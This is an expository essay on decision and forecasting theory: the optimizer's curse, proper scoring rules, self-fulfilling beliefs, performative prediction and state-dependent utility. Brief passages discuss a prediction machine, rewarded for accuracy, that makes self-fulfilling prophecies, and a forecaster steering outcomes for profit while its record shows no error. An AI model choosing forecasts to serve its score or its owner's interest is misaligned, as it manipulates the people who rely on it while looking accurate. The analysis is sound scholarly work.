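Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It also occurs when some plans really are better than others, as long as the estimates for each are right on average:

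1. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best plan, or the council would have chosen that one.
2. The estimate for the truly best plan is right on average.
3. The truly best plan is worth at least as much as the chosen one.

So the chosen plan's estimate must, on average, be at least as high as its true value, and it will be higher if the council sometimes picks the wrong plan. Suppose three plans have true values one standard error apart. The council will choose the best one 73% of the time, but will still overestimate the value of its choice by an average of 0.54 standard errors. Smith and Winkler (2007) published the 0.54 figure as a correction to their original 0.22.

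Picking the highest of several probability estimates also tends to produce a forecast that is too high. Suppose each of ten grant applications has a 10% chance of success, and the council's estimates of those chances have a standard error of 3 percentage points. The application that looks most promising will have an estimated chance of about 10 + 1.54 × 3 = 14.6%. The council's desire for a grant has affected the forecast only through the choice of which estimate to use. An inspector who looks for danger can make the same mistake. If ten dams are equally safe, the estimated chance of failure for the one that looks most dangerous will usually be too high.

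People can easily mistake this effect for wishful thinking or dishonesty. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 highway contracts in California from 2000 to 2014, for which the state usually chose the lowest bid. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion, but the state paid $27.65 billion, an overrun of about 11%. This might have happened because bids were too low in general, or because the state was selecting bids that happened to be too low.

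To separate these explanations, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö used 131 contracts with only one bid, where no selection among bids was possible. They estimated that general underbidding accounted for 24% of the overrun and selection for 67%, with 9% unexplained. The margins of error were wide, from 0 to 45% for general underbidding and from 49 to 82% for selection. The method also assumes that contracts with one bid had the same kind of errors as the others. Still, anyone comparing only the winning bids with the final costs would have blamed the whole overrun on bad estimates.

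### Correcting the estimate after choosing a plan

One remedy is *shrinkage*, which means moving each estimate towards the average value of similar plans. If the estimates are right on average and both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve, the formula is:

**Adjusted estimate = *m* + [σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (estimate − *m*)**

Here *m* is the average true value of such plans, σ² is the variance of their true values, and τ² is the variance of the errors. In the example of ten worthless plans, the true values don't vary, so σ² is 0 and the formula correctly adjusts every estimate to 0. If true values vary as much as the errors, the formula moves each estimate halfway to *m*.

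If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage doesn't change which plan comes first. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stressed that the curse means the planner expects too much from the choice, not that the choice was bad. But expecting too much can lead to a bad decision later. If the council thinks its best river plan is worth 1.54, it may choose that plan over a new school roof worth 1, even if the roof is worth more.

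Shrinkage can change how options rank when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose that *m* is 0 and σ² is 1. An engineer estimates that an untried dredging method is worth 3, with an error variance of 4, and that a higher barrier is worth 2, with an error variance of 0.25. The adjusted estimates are 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 for dredging and 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 for the barrier, so the council should choose the barrier.

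Shrinkage needs an estimate of what similar plans are usually worth. When Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) recommended this remedy, one reader objected that it wasn't obvious what estimate to use. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö had thousands of past bids, but a council with no records would have to guess. Its members' hopes could then bias the guess, for example if they compared a favourite plan only with past successes.

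After choosing a plan, the council can avoid this difficulty by asking another engineer to value it using new data. If the new errors are unrelated to the old ones, this second estimate will be right on average, which in the example of ten worthless plans means 0. The council shouldn't average the two estimates, because that would give 0.77 and leave half the error. Nor should it get fresh estimates for several leading plans and quote the highest, since this would bring the curse back.

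### Paying forecasters to state what they believe

A planner who relies on forecasters needs some way to grade them. A *scoring rule* scores each forecast by comparing the stated probability with what happened. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives them a worse expected score.

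The best-known example is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Suppose a hydrologist believes that the probability of a flood is *p* but reports *q*. Her penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the river floods and *q*² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Her expected penalty is:

***p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)**

Her answer doesn't affect the last term, *p*(1 − *p*). The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is smallest when *q* = *p*, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes.

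The rule would no longer be proper if it didn't square the error. If the penalty were 1 − *q* in a flood and *q* otherwise, a hydrologist who believed the chance was 10% would expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8*q*, which she would minimize by reporting 0%.

A proper scoring rule removes a reason to misreport beliefs, but it can't make the beliefs accurate. The shock experiment used a proper rule to pay participants for their stated confidence, and their beliefs were still biased. The incentive was also weak for small errors. Even with a prize of €20, misstating a belief by ten percentage points would have cost a participant only about 20 cents on average.

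### Counting some errors more heavily

The council may feel that a bad forecast matters more when the river floods. Suppose it therefore multiplies the hydrologist's penalty by *k* in flood seasons and leaves it unchanged in others. Her expected penalty becomes:

***kp*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²**

To find her best answer, differentiate with respect to *q* and set the result to zero. This gives (1 − *p*)*q* = *kp*(1 − *q*), and therefore:

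***q* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)**

If she believes the chance of a flood is 10% and *k* is 10, her best answer is 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. The council wanted more accurate flood forecasts, but it has given her a reason to exaggerate the risk.

It could instead multiply the penalty for the flood question by 10, whether or not the river floods. The table shows the expected penalties for a hydrologist who believes the chance of a flood is 10%.

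| Forecast | Ordinary Brier score | Penalty × 10 only if it floods | Penalty × 10 whatever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 53% | 0.27 | 0.47 | 2.75 |

A weight fixed in advance multiplies every possible penalty for a question by the same number, so the honest answer remains the best. If the council gives floods a weight of 10 and herons 1, the hydrologist has good reason to spend more time on floods, but no reason to misreport either. The weight can depend on anything known beforehand, such as the time of year. It shouldn't depend on the outcome or on her answer, because she could then lower her expected penalty by misreporting.

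An exaggerated forecast leads the town to count the severity of a flood twice, once in the probability and again in the loss. The town would multiply 53% by its loss of 50 and expect to lose 26.5 without protection, when the correct figure is 5. The exaggeration can also mislead people with different losses. If the hydrologist came to believe the chance was 30%, she would report 81%, just above the farm's threshold of 80%, and the farm would buy protection it shouldn't.

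Someone who knew the weight could undo the exaggeration, because the formula multiplies the odds by *k*. If *k* is 10, odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9, or 53%, and dividing the odds by 10 restores the original 10%. But this works only if the hydrologist responds to the incentive exactly as the formula assumes. The people Harris and colleagues studied may have made a similar adjustment without any formal scoring rule, by imagining that missing a disaster would be worse than raising a false alarm. Nobody could recover their true beliefs without knowing how much worse they thought a miss would be.

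### Judging forecasters only by disasters

After a disaster, people often ask who saw it coming. This is an extreme version of the council's mistake, because it counts forecasts only when the disaster happens. As *k* increases, the best answer under the formula approaches 100%, whatever the forecaster believes.

For example, suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a flood every season and another gives 90%, and the river floods in one season out of ten. In the flood season, their Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.01, so the second forecaster looks far better. Over all ten seasons, their average penalties are 0.09 and 0.73. Judging them only on the flood season would miss the second forecaster's nine false alarms.

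When people judge forecasters only on extreme events, a forecaster can look better by exaggerating than by being honest. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. It used theory, simulations and forecasts of US inflation and economic growth to show that even proper scoring rules can favour worse forecasters if someone applies them only to cases that turned out to be extreme. Selecting cases in which the forecast was high is safe, because the forecasts were available before anyone knew the outcome, but it can miss disasters that nobody predicted.

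*Threshold-weighted* scores let a planner emphasise extreme events without creating this problem. Suppose the hydrologist states the chances of the river rising above one, two and three metres. The council calculates a Brier score for each height, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It might use weights of 1, 10 and 10 if only heights above two metres threaten the town.

The council uses all three weights every season, including dry ones. If the hydrologist gives a 90% chance of the river passing two metres and it stays low, her penalty for that height is therefore 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. Because each part of the score is a Brier score with a fixed weight, she still minimises her expected penalty by reporting the probabilities she believes. The same method works for a forecast that covers every possible height, with an integral in place of the sum. But the council shouldn't give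 the lower heights a weight of zero unless it doesn't care about them, because the hydrologist could then say anything about them without affecting her score.

### Importance that depends on the facts

Some philosophers use scoring rules to explain what people should believe as well as what they should report. In this approach, called *epistemic utility theory*, they treat the accuracy of beliefs as a kind of value and ask which beliefs a person should expect to be most accurate. They usually require the measure of accuracy to be proper, because otherwise people with reasonable beliefs could expect other beliefs to score better than their own.

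Levinstein (2019), in *An Objection of Varying Importance to Epistemic Utility Theory*, argued that this requirement conflicts with the fact that some truths matter more than others, and that how much a truth matters often depends on other facts. If the theory gives beliefs more weight in the possible worlds where they matter more, ordinary measures of accuracy stop being proper. Levinstein saw no good way for the theory to avoid this problem.

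In the flood example, weighting accuracy by how much it matters could push a person's belief close to certainty without any new evidence. Suppose she thinks that the chance of a flood is 10% and that accuracy matters ten times as much if there is one. Under this weighting, she should expect a belief of 53% to be better than her own. If she adopted it, she should then expect 92% to be better, and after that 99%.

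The simplest reply is that importance should determine which questions people investigate, but shouldn't be part of the measure of accuracy. This fits Weber's view of the social sciences. A planner can easily accept the reply, since the planner will take importance into account when it uses the belief to make a decision. The reply is harder to accept for anyone who wants epistemic utility theory to cover everything that makes a belief worth having, because on that view knowing whether a dam is safe is a greater achievement than knowing how many stones are in the riverbed.

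A defender could also divide a question into parts whose importance is fixed. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flood, and the road to the hospital has a 50% chance of closing if there is a flood and a 5% chance otherwise. The overall chance that it closes is 9.5%. If accuracy about the road counts ten times as much during a flood, the best answer under a weighted Brier score is 29%. But the council can ask for two forecasts, one graded only if the river floods and the other only if it doesn't. Even if the council gives the flood forecast ten times the weight, the best answers are still the honest ones, 50% and 5%.

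This works because the importance of the road depends on a different event. It doesn't help the council estimate the chance of a flood, because assuming that the river has flooded already answers that question.

For that question, the council could keep its outcome-dependent weights but do the exaggerating itself. If the hydrologist reported 10%, the council would use the formula to convert this to 53% and grade the converted figure. Reporting 10% would then be her best answer, because 53% is the figure that scores best under those weights. The resulting score is proper, but it no longer measures accuracy multiplied by importance. In a dry season, her penalty for saying 10% would rise from 0.01 to about 0.28, although a dry season was supposed to be the unimportant case. Levinstein could fairly object that this changes the measure he was asking about. A defender could answer that the original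 measure was already a poor test of how well she understands the river, because it pushes a person from 10% to near certainty without any evidence.

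## When the plan changes the probabilities

Planners can often make an outcome more likely by wanting it, because they then work harder to achieve it. For example, whether a town finishes a levee depends partly on how hard its residents work, which depends on how much they want the levee. A good forecast of whether they will finish it therefore has to take into account what they want.

### A climber who has to believe

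The philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe*, imagined a climber trapped in the Alps whose only escape is a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it and has no evidence that he can do it. If he is confident, his feet will be steady and he will probably make it. If he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, then jump in despair and fall. James concluded that in such cases it is wise to believe what one desires, because "faith creates its own verification". He did not extend this to the movements of the stars or the facts of history, where he thought wishes could only obscure judgement.

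James wrote as if the climber's belief made it certain that he would land or fall. The case is less tidy with probabilities. Suppose the climber's chance of landing is 20% if he is sure he will fall, 80% if he is sure he will land, and rises steadily in between:

**Chance of landing = 0.2 + 0.6 × confidence**

His confidence is accurate only at 50%, because his chance of surviving is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. But he is using that confidence as a source of courage as well as a forecast. Certainty would give him the most courage and raise his chance of surviving to 80%, but it would be a poor forecast because he would still have a 20% chance of dying.

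### Assigning probabilities to one's own choices

The climber also has to decide whether to jump. Philosophers disagree about whether he can think "there is a 70% chance that I will jump" while he is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that he shouldn't assign such a probability, and Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, based his argument on bets. Suppose a council prefers dredging the river to waiting, and a bookmaker offers it a ticket that pays 10 if it dredges. The council can profit by buying the ticket at any price below 10 and then dredging. If the price someone will pay for a bet measures their probability, the council must be certain that it will dredge. But then waiting is no longer a real possibility from the council's point of view, so the council has nothing left to decide. Levi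 thought that a theory of rational choice should sometimes reject options that are really available. He accepted that the council could assign probabilities to its own options without contradicting itself, as long as it didn't use them to calculate expected values, but he thought they would then be useless for deliberation.

The argument depends heavily on the link between probabilities and bets. Rabinowicz rejected it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, pointing out that a bet can't measure a probability if offering the bet changes it. That doesn't show there is no probability to measure. Similarly, water has a temperature even if a hot thermometer may warm it and give a misleading reading.

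The philosopher James Joyce defended such probabilities, though he agreed with Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. He thought that people need beliefs about their own decisions to understand themselves as causing what they do. In his view, the council grows more confident that it will decide to dredge as it sees that dredging is better, and the council has decided once it is certain. Joyce argued that this isn't wishful thinking because the belief is self-fulfilling, so growing more confident gives the council evidence that its confidence is justified. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) also defended probabilities for one's own options and suggested many theoretical uses for them. He noted that if Levi were right, people would have gaps in their probabilities whenever they deliberated rationally.

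Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argued that much of this dispute is about words. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief, while Frank Ramsey treated the two as different things. In Liu and Price's example, a man's phone estimates what he will do from his past purchases and restaurant bookings. Whether he "has" a probability for his next choice then depends on whether the phone counts as part of him. Liu and Price also found that Joyce and Ramsey agree about later choices. Joyce held that people who see themselves as free may ignore evidence about what they are likely to choose, but only for the choice they are making now, and Ramsey allowed that people can forecast their own later actions.

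### A separate forecast for each action

Planners can avoid most of this dispute by forecasting what would follow from each action, without forecasting which action they will take. Ramsey observed in 1929 that people can have a degree of belief in p given q without having any definite degree of belief in q. Calculating an action's expected utility requires no probabilities other than these conditional ones, so the town can decide whether to build a barrier without first estimating how likely it is to build one. Decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen under each option, are an attempt to get these conditional forecasts.

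A conditional forecast has to describe what the action would cause, which may differ from what usually accompanies it. Suppose the streets flood in 30% of the seasons when the town lays sandbags and in 5% of the seasons when it doesn't. The town lays sandbags only when the river is already high, so these figures don't mean that the town would be safer without sandbags.

### Resolutions that people usually break

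Conditional forecasts work best when the planner can carry out the whole action at once, and are harder to use for a sustained effort. Suppose volunteers offer to clear debris from the river every weekend, using equipment that costs 0.5. The chance of a flood will fall from 10% to 2% if they keep this up all season, but will stay at 10% if they give up. The town can instead buy the usual barrier for 4. An unprotected flood would cost the town 50.

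If we assume the volunteers will keep going, their plan looks good, with an expected cost of 0.02 × 50 + 0.5 = 1.5, including the equipment. But suppose that volunteers have kept only three in ten such resolutions. The chance of a flood if they start is then 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%, and the expected cost is 0.076 × 50 + 0.5 = 4.3, so the barrier is better.

The first forecast depends on the volunteers choosing to continue every weekend, but today the council can only choose to start the plan. The plan is better than the barrier only if the chance that the volunteers keep going is above 37.5%, so the council has to estimate how much they will want to be at the river on a wet Sunday in March.

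The volunteers themselves are in a more awkward position. In *evidence agency and bad faith*, an interview with 3:16 AM, the philosopher Berislav Marušić described the problem of promising to do something despite evidence that you may not do it. A volunteer who promises to carry on seems insincere if she believes there is a good chance she will give up, and seems to be ignoring her evidence if she believes she will carry on. She might promise only to try, but *Promising to Try* (2015) sets out Marušić's reply. If trying includes resisting the temptation to stay at home, her evidence counts against that promise too. If it doesn't, she has hardly committed herself to anything.

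Marušić argued in *Promising against the Evidence* that a person can sometimes rationally believe, against her evidence, that she will do something. On his view, whether she keeps going is up to her, so she should answer the question by deciding what to do instead of by studying her record. This describes well what making a serious promise is like, but it would be dangerous to use her answer in the council's calculation. If she sits on the council and votes against the barrier because she "will" be there every weekend, the whole town bears the risk that she won't. The council should use the 30%, adjusted for any evidence that public promises make people more likely to persist.

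### Believing in a project

Anna Salamon's essay *Believing In* (2024) suggests that the volunteer can keep both attitudes if she doesn't confuse them. Salamon once asked people at a workshop to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". At first she thought they were confused, but she came to think that people use "believe" for two different things. An ordinary belief is like a bet on something that the belief doesn't affect. *Believing in* something is more like backing a project on the fundraising website Kickstarter, because backing it helps it succeed. It makes sense to prefer good projects when deciding what to back, but the fact that an outcome would be good is no reason to predict it.

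Salamon gave the example of writing a difficult email. She might aim to finish in three hours because that helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence, even though she expects it to take longer. If she has to schedule a meeting for afterwards, she should use the time she expects to finish. Similarly, the volunteer can organise her weekends around clearing the river and still advise the council to buy the barrier.

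It is less clear that James's climber could do this. He could if wholehearted commitment is enough to steady his feet, since he can commit himself fully without overestimating his chances, but not if only a real expectation of landing will steady them. Salamon reported that she needed about 20 hours of practice with difficult games to learn to play fully to win while knowing that she would probably lose. This is encouraging, but it is one person's experience, and she asked readers for theirs.

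In the discussion of *believing in*, one reader thought that Salamon might have separated two things that reinforce each other, since a project's chance of success is a reason to back it, and backing it improves that chance. *little echo*, a short response, accepts her distinction but endorses a strict rule for predictions, under which people should use beliefs only to describe what is true, and should use a plan if they need something good to happen. It quotes "I believe that we will win", an advertisement for the US men's football team at the 2014 World Cup, which the team did not win.

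### A levee with two accurate forecasts

The rule that beliefs should be true doesn't always settle what to believe. Suppose the residents want to build a shared levee, which has an 80% chance of being finished if they contribute money and a 20% chance if they don't. They contribute only if the town's hydrologist publishes a forecast of at least 50%, because they don't want to pay for a levee that will probably remain half-built.

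| Published forecast | Do residents contribute? | Actual chance of finishing | Is the forecast accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 80% | No |
| 80% | Yes | 80% | Yes |
| 50% | Yes | 80% | No |
| 49% | No | 20% | No |
| 20% | No | 20% | Yes |

The hydrologist can publish either 80% or 20% and be right. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both cases, so she can't use the scoring rule to choose between them. More data about the river or the residents wouldn't help, because she already knows exactly what each forecast would lead to.

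To choose well between the tied forecasts, the hydrologist has to know what the levee is worth to the residents. If a finished levee is worth *V* to them and their contributions cost *C*, publishing 80% gives them 0.8*V* − *C* on average, while publishing 20% gives them 0.2*V*. The higher forecast is better for them if *C* is less than 0.6*V*. With a levee worth 10 and contributions of 3, they would get 5 from the higher forecast and 2 from the lower one. If contributions cost 7, they would get 1 from the higher forecast and 2 from the lower one, so the lower forecast would be better.

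She could instead publish both conditional forecasts, 80% if residents contribute and 20% if they don't. These are true whatever happens, and they let residents judge for themselves how much the outcome is worth. But each resident controls only one contribution and still has to guess what the others will do, so a rumour could determine whether enough people contribute. The town could solve this by collecting pledges and taking the money only if enough people sign up, as Kickstarter does. Residents could then compare the two results without guessing what others will do. Once enough had pledged, the accurate forecast would be 80%.

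Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) describes the problem informally. People developing a prediction machine start to worry that rewarding it for accuracy will lead it to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a trusted machine that predicts share prices. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true. One remedy they discuss is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This would give the hydrologist a single answer, but not necessarily the better one. If residents would keep their money without a forecast, the answer is 20%, and publishing it would leave the levee unfinished.

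The forecast with the better expected score can also lead to the worse result. Suppose the levee has only a 5% chance of being finished without contributions. The accurate forecasts are now 80% and 5%, with expected Brier penalties of 0.16 and 0.0475. A hydrologist who cared only about her score would publish 5%, because failure after that forecast is more certain than success after a forecast of 80%.

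### Performative prediction

Computer scientists call a forecast *performative* if making it changes what it is about. Perdomo and colleagues set out a general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which covers models that make many predictions at once. For a single forecast, let *R*(*q*, *r*) be the expected penalty for forecast *r* when people have seen forecast *q* and responded to it. Their two main definitions then become:

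- ***q* is stable** if *R*(*q*, *q*) is no greater than *R*(*q*, *r*) for any other *r*. Once people have responded to *q*, no other forecast would have scored better.
- ***q* is optimal** if *R*(*q*, *q*) is no greater than *R*(*r*, *r*) for any other *r*. No other forecast would score better if people saw that one instead.

Under the Brier score, a forecast is stable exactly when it is accurate. In the original levee example, 80% and 20% are both stable and both optimal. If the chance without contributions is 5% instead, 80% and 5% are both stable, but only 5% is optimal. "Optimal" means only that the forecast minimizes the forecaster's penalty, so the optimal forecast may be the one that leaves the town without a levee.

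Perdomo and colleagues pointed out that a stable model need not be optimal and an optimal one need not be stable. James's climber shows how far apart they can be:

| Climber's confidence | Chance of landing | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

His only accurate forecast has the worst score of any forecast he could make. The two best scores in the table come from being certain of landing and being certain of falling, and neither forecast is accurate. The Brier score is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

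Forecasters often respond to errors by matching their forecasts to the latest results. If many climbers jumped with 90% confidence, 74% would land. If the next group were told 74%, about 64% would land. If the group after that were told 64%, about 59% would land, and the figures would keep falling towards 50%. Each update would look like a correction, but each group would be less likely to survive than the last, and the Brier penalty would rise. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example where methods for finding stable models reach the worst possible score. It also shows that a stable model can be worse than the optimal one by any amount, because the search for stability can leave out how strongly people respond.

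According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), most later research has nevertheless focused on stable models, because finding optimal ones requires much stricter assumptions. One method for finding an optimal model first estimates how predictions change the data, then chooses the best model. To use it, the hydrologist would need to know about the residents' 50% threshold as well as levees.

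Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors may predict an illness in order to prevent it. Suppose the residents contribute only when they are worried, so that a forecast below 50% leads to an 80% chance of finishing the levee and a forecast of 50% or more leads to a 20% chance. No single published forecast can then be accurate. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses a similar limit on predicting people who are free to choose, even for someone who knows everything about them and their situation. In the levee example, the conditional forecasts would still be accurate, at 80% with contributions and 20% without them. If the residents instead responded gradually, so that the chance of finishing fell steadily from 80% to 20% as the forecast rose from 0 to 100%, a single forecast of 50% would also be accurate.

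Whether a forecaster looks accurate also depends on how closely people check. In the example with the worried residents, a hydrologist who alternated between forecasts of 49% and 50% over many projects would see half the levees finished. Someone who rounded her forecasts to the nearest ten would think her perfectly calibrated, but someone who separated them would find that 80% of the levees were finished after a 49% forecast and 20% after a 50% forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies predictors that influence outcomes but whose predictions computational tests can't tell apart from the real results. For yes-or-no outcomes, it proves that a *multicalibrated* predictor, roughly one that is calibrated within many overlapping groups at once, is also approximately stable under standard penalties such as squared error. This is a strong guarantee of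 accuracy, but forecasts of 80% and 20% would both meet it in the original levee example.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding methods to produce models that work well on the data they bring about. A town could try to get the levee it wants by adding its own losses to the hydrologist's penalty. She would then have a reason to publish 80%, but she would be choosing on the town's behalf, and in other cases she would have a reason to publish something false. By the same calculation, she would tell the climber that he was certain to land.

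A forecaster may also have a stake in the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* uses the term *performative power* for a firm's ability to steer people with its predictions, and warns that firms can use it to make outcomes more profitable for themselves. A company that sells pumps, for example, might do better if the town had no levee. It could publish the 20% forecast so that residents keep their money instead of contributing to the levee, and then sell them pumps. Checking the company's record would reveal no error, because levees given this forecast would be finished 20% of the time. The residents could see what they had lost only if someone also told them that their contributions would have raised the chance to 80%.

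## Reading beliefs and values off choices

A forecaster with something to sell may be careful about what it publishes, so an observer might prefer to infer beliefs from actions. But a town may pay a lot for flood insurance without expecting a flood, because it expects to need the money badly if one comes.

Economists often measure beliefs through bets. Suppose an observer offers the town a ticket that pays 1 if the river floods this season and nothing otherwise. If money is worth the same to the town in wet and dry seasons, a town that believes the chance is 10% will pay up to 0.10 for the ticket. Now suppose money is worth twice as much to the town in a flood, because it will have houses to repair. At a price of *x*, the town gains 1 − *x* in a flood and loses *x* otherwise, so it breaks even when:

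**0.1 × 2 × (1 − *x*) = 0.9 × *x***

The town will therefore pay at most 2/11 of a dollar, or about 18 cents, for a ticket worth a dollar. An observer who doesn't know about the repairs will conclude that the town believes the probability is 18%.

If money is worth *k* times as much in a flood, a town that believes *p* will pay up to *kp*/(*kp* + 1 − *p*), which is also the best answer under a score that counts errors *k* times as heavily in a flood. The observer has one price and two unknowns:

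| Town's belief | Value of money in a flood, compared with a dry season | Highest price for the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 4 times | 0.18 |
| 10% | 2 times | 0.18 |
| 18.2% | the same | 0.18 |
| 30.8% | half | 0.18 |

Pricing more tickets doesn't help separate the town's beliefs from its values. The town that puts the chance at 10% will pay up to 9/11 for a ticket on a dry season, so its two prices add up to 1, as probabilities should. Financial traders routinely use option prices to calculate similar numbers, called "risk-neutral probabilities", which tend to overstate the chance of a crash because investors value money more when the rest of their savings has shrunk.

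### What Savage's theorem assumes

Savage's theorem gives a consistent planner exactly one probability for each event, but only by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, set out the reason in one line of algebra. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of state *s* and *u*(*x*) the utility of prize *x*. For any other probabilities *q*(*s*), provided that neither set contains a zero:

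***p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*) = *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) × *u*(*x*)]**

Expected utility is a sum of products like these, so a planner with probabilities *q* and the utilities in square brackets will make all the same choices as a planner with *p* and *u*. An observer can't tell the two planners apart from their choices alone. The bracketed utilities change from state to state even when the prize doesn't, which economists call *state-dependent utility*.

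Frank Ramsey's method has the same weakness. He started from an event that the planner doesn't care about for its own sake, so that bets on it would reveal a probability of one half. Baccelli pointed out that the observer has to assume this indifference, because the bets would look the same if the planner did care about the event.

The best-known challenge to Savage came from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). It concerns a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. An observer wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), the man might feel about money in four different ways if she died:

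| If his wife dies, the man would | What an observer finds |
|---|---|
| become more cautious about money | His bets contradict each other |
| renounce the world and prefer less money to more | He seems to think her death less likely than an impossible event |
| stop caring about anything | He seems certain that she will live |
| enjoy money half as much | He seems to give her a 2/3 chance when he believes 1/2 |

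The cautious man's preference between two bets can reverse when the prize changes. Suppose he thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and his utility for *x* dollars is *x* if she lives and √*x* if she dies. He can bet on her death, or on her surviving and a one-in-five draw also coming up, which has a 10% chance. For a prize of 100, the bet on the draw is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. For a prize of 9, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so he switches. This violates one of Savage's axioms, so an observer can tell that something is wrong. The observer can't tell this about a man who would stop caring about money if she died, or would enjoy it half as much, because his choices satisfy all the axioms.

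Savage replied that the example describes the prizes badly. "$50 and she is alive" is a different prize from "$50 and she is dead", and each could have a constant value. But his theory would then require the man to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that delivers "$50 and she is alive" even if the operation kills her. Baccelli also objected that this reply makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, although insurance economists study it without difficulty. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

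Some theorists think this isn't a problem, because an observer who assumes constant utility will still predict the planner's bets correctly. Tsakas replied that people often want to know someone's belief for their own use, as when an investor consults a property expert. Suppose a riverside inn should buy flood protection if the chance of a flood is above 15%. If its owner infers an 18% chance from the town's bets, she will buy protection that she would have turned down at 10%.

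### Ranking good and bad news

An observer might hope to do better by learning the planner's preferences about things it can't choose, such as whether the river floods. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory of such preferences, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out much of its mathematics. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* explains that Savage treated states and consequences as different kinds of thing, giving probabilities to states and utilities to consequences, whereas Jeffrey gave both probabilities and utilities to ways the world might be.

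In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, a planner ranks *propositions*, such as "the river floods", much as people rank pieces of news. The *desirability* of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. Even if an observer knows the whole ranking, many different sets of probabilities and desirabilities may fit it.

Let *P*(*X*) be the probability of a proposition *X* and *D*(*X*) its desirability, on a scale where the average over everything that might happen is 0. For a suitable number *c*, a new pair fits the same ranking:

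***P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*) × [1 + *cD*(*X*)]**

***D*′(*X*) = *D*(*X*) / [1 + *cD*(*X*)]**

The expression in brackets has to be positive for every possible proposition. The new probabilities still add up to 1 because the average desirability is 0. The ranking stays the same because *D*′ goes up whenever *D* does. (The full transformation also allows the usual changes to the zero and unit of the utility scale.)

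Suppose the town gives a flood a probability of 0.1 and a utility of −9, and no flood a probability of 0.9 and a utility of +1. With *c* = 0.05, the probability of a flood becomes 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 and its utility −9/0.55, or about −16.4. The probability of no flood becomes 0.945 and its utility about +0.95. The table divides the seasons without a flood equally into good harvests worth 3 and poor ones worth −1, to show that the ranking also holds for less obvious prospects.

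| Prospect | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good harvest, no flood | 0.45 | 3 | 0.518 | 2.61 |
| No flood | 0.9 | 1 | 0.945 | 0.95 |
| Either a flood or a good harvest | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.573 | 0.79 |
| Poor harvest, no flood | 0.45 | −1 | 0.428 | −1.05 |
| Flood | 0.1 | −9 | 0.055 | −16.4 |

Both desirability columns rank the prospects in the same order, although the new town thinks a flood is about half as likely and minds it nearly twice as much.

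How much the probabilities can change depends on how good and bad outcomes could be. In the table, *c* can be anything between −1/3 and 1/9, so the chance of a flood can be anything between 0 and 40%. Suppose the town also recognised outcomes as good as +99 and as bad as −99, but so rare that the averages for flood and no flood stayed the same. The chance of a flood would then have to be between about 9.1% and 10.9%. If there were no limit to how good or bad outcomes could be, only the original 10% would fit.

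### Does the planner have a separate belief?

In "Probability is Real, and Value is Complex" (2018), Abram Demski drew each event as an arrow, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its utility as the vertical one. Rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities and utilities but preserves the preference ranking of the events. Demski took this to suggest that neither quantity means much without the other, and that a probability may be better understood as a measure of how much the planner cares about what happens in a possible world. For example, someone who gives heads a 90% chance acts like someone who cares nine times as much about what happens if a coin lands heads as about what happens if it lands tails. They would rather have a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, but they don't necessarily want it to land heads.

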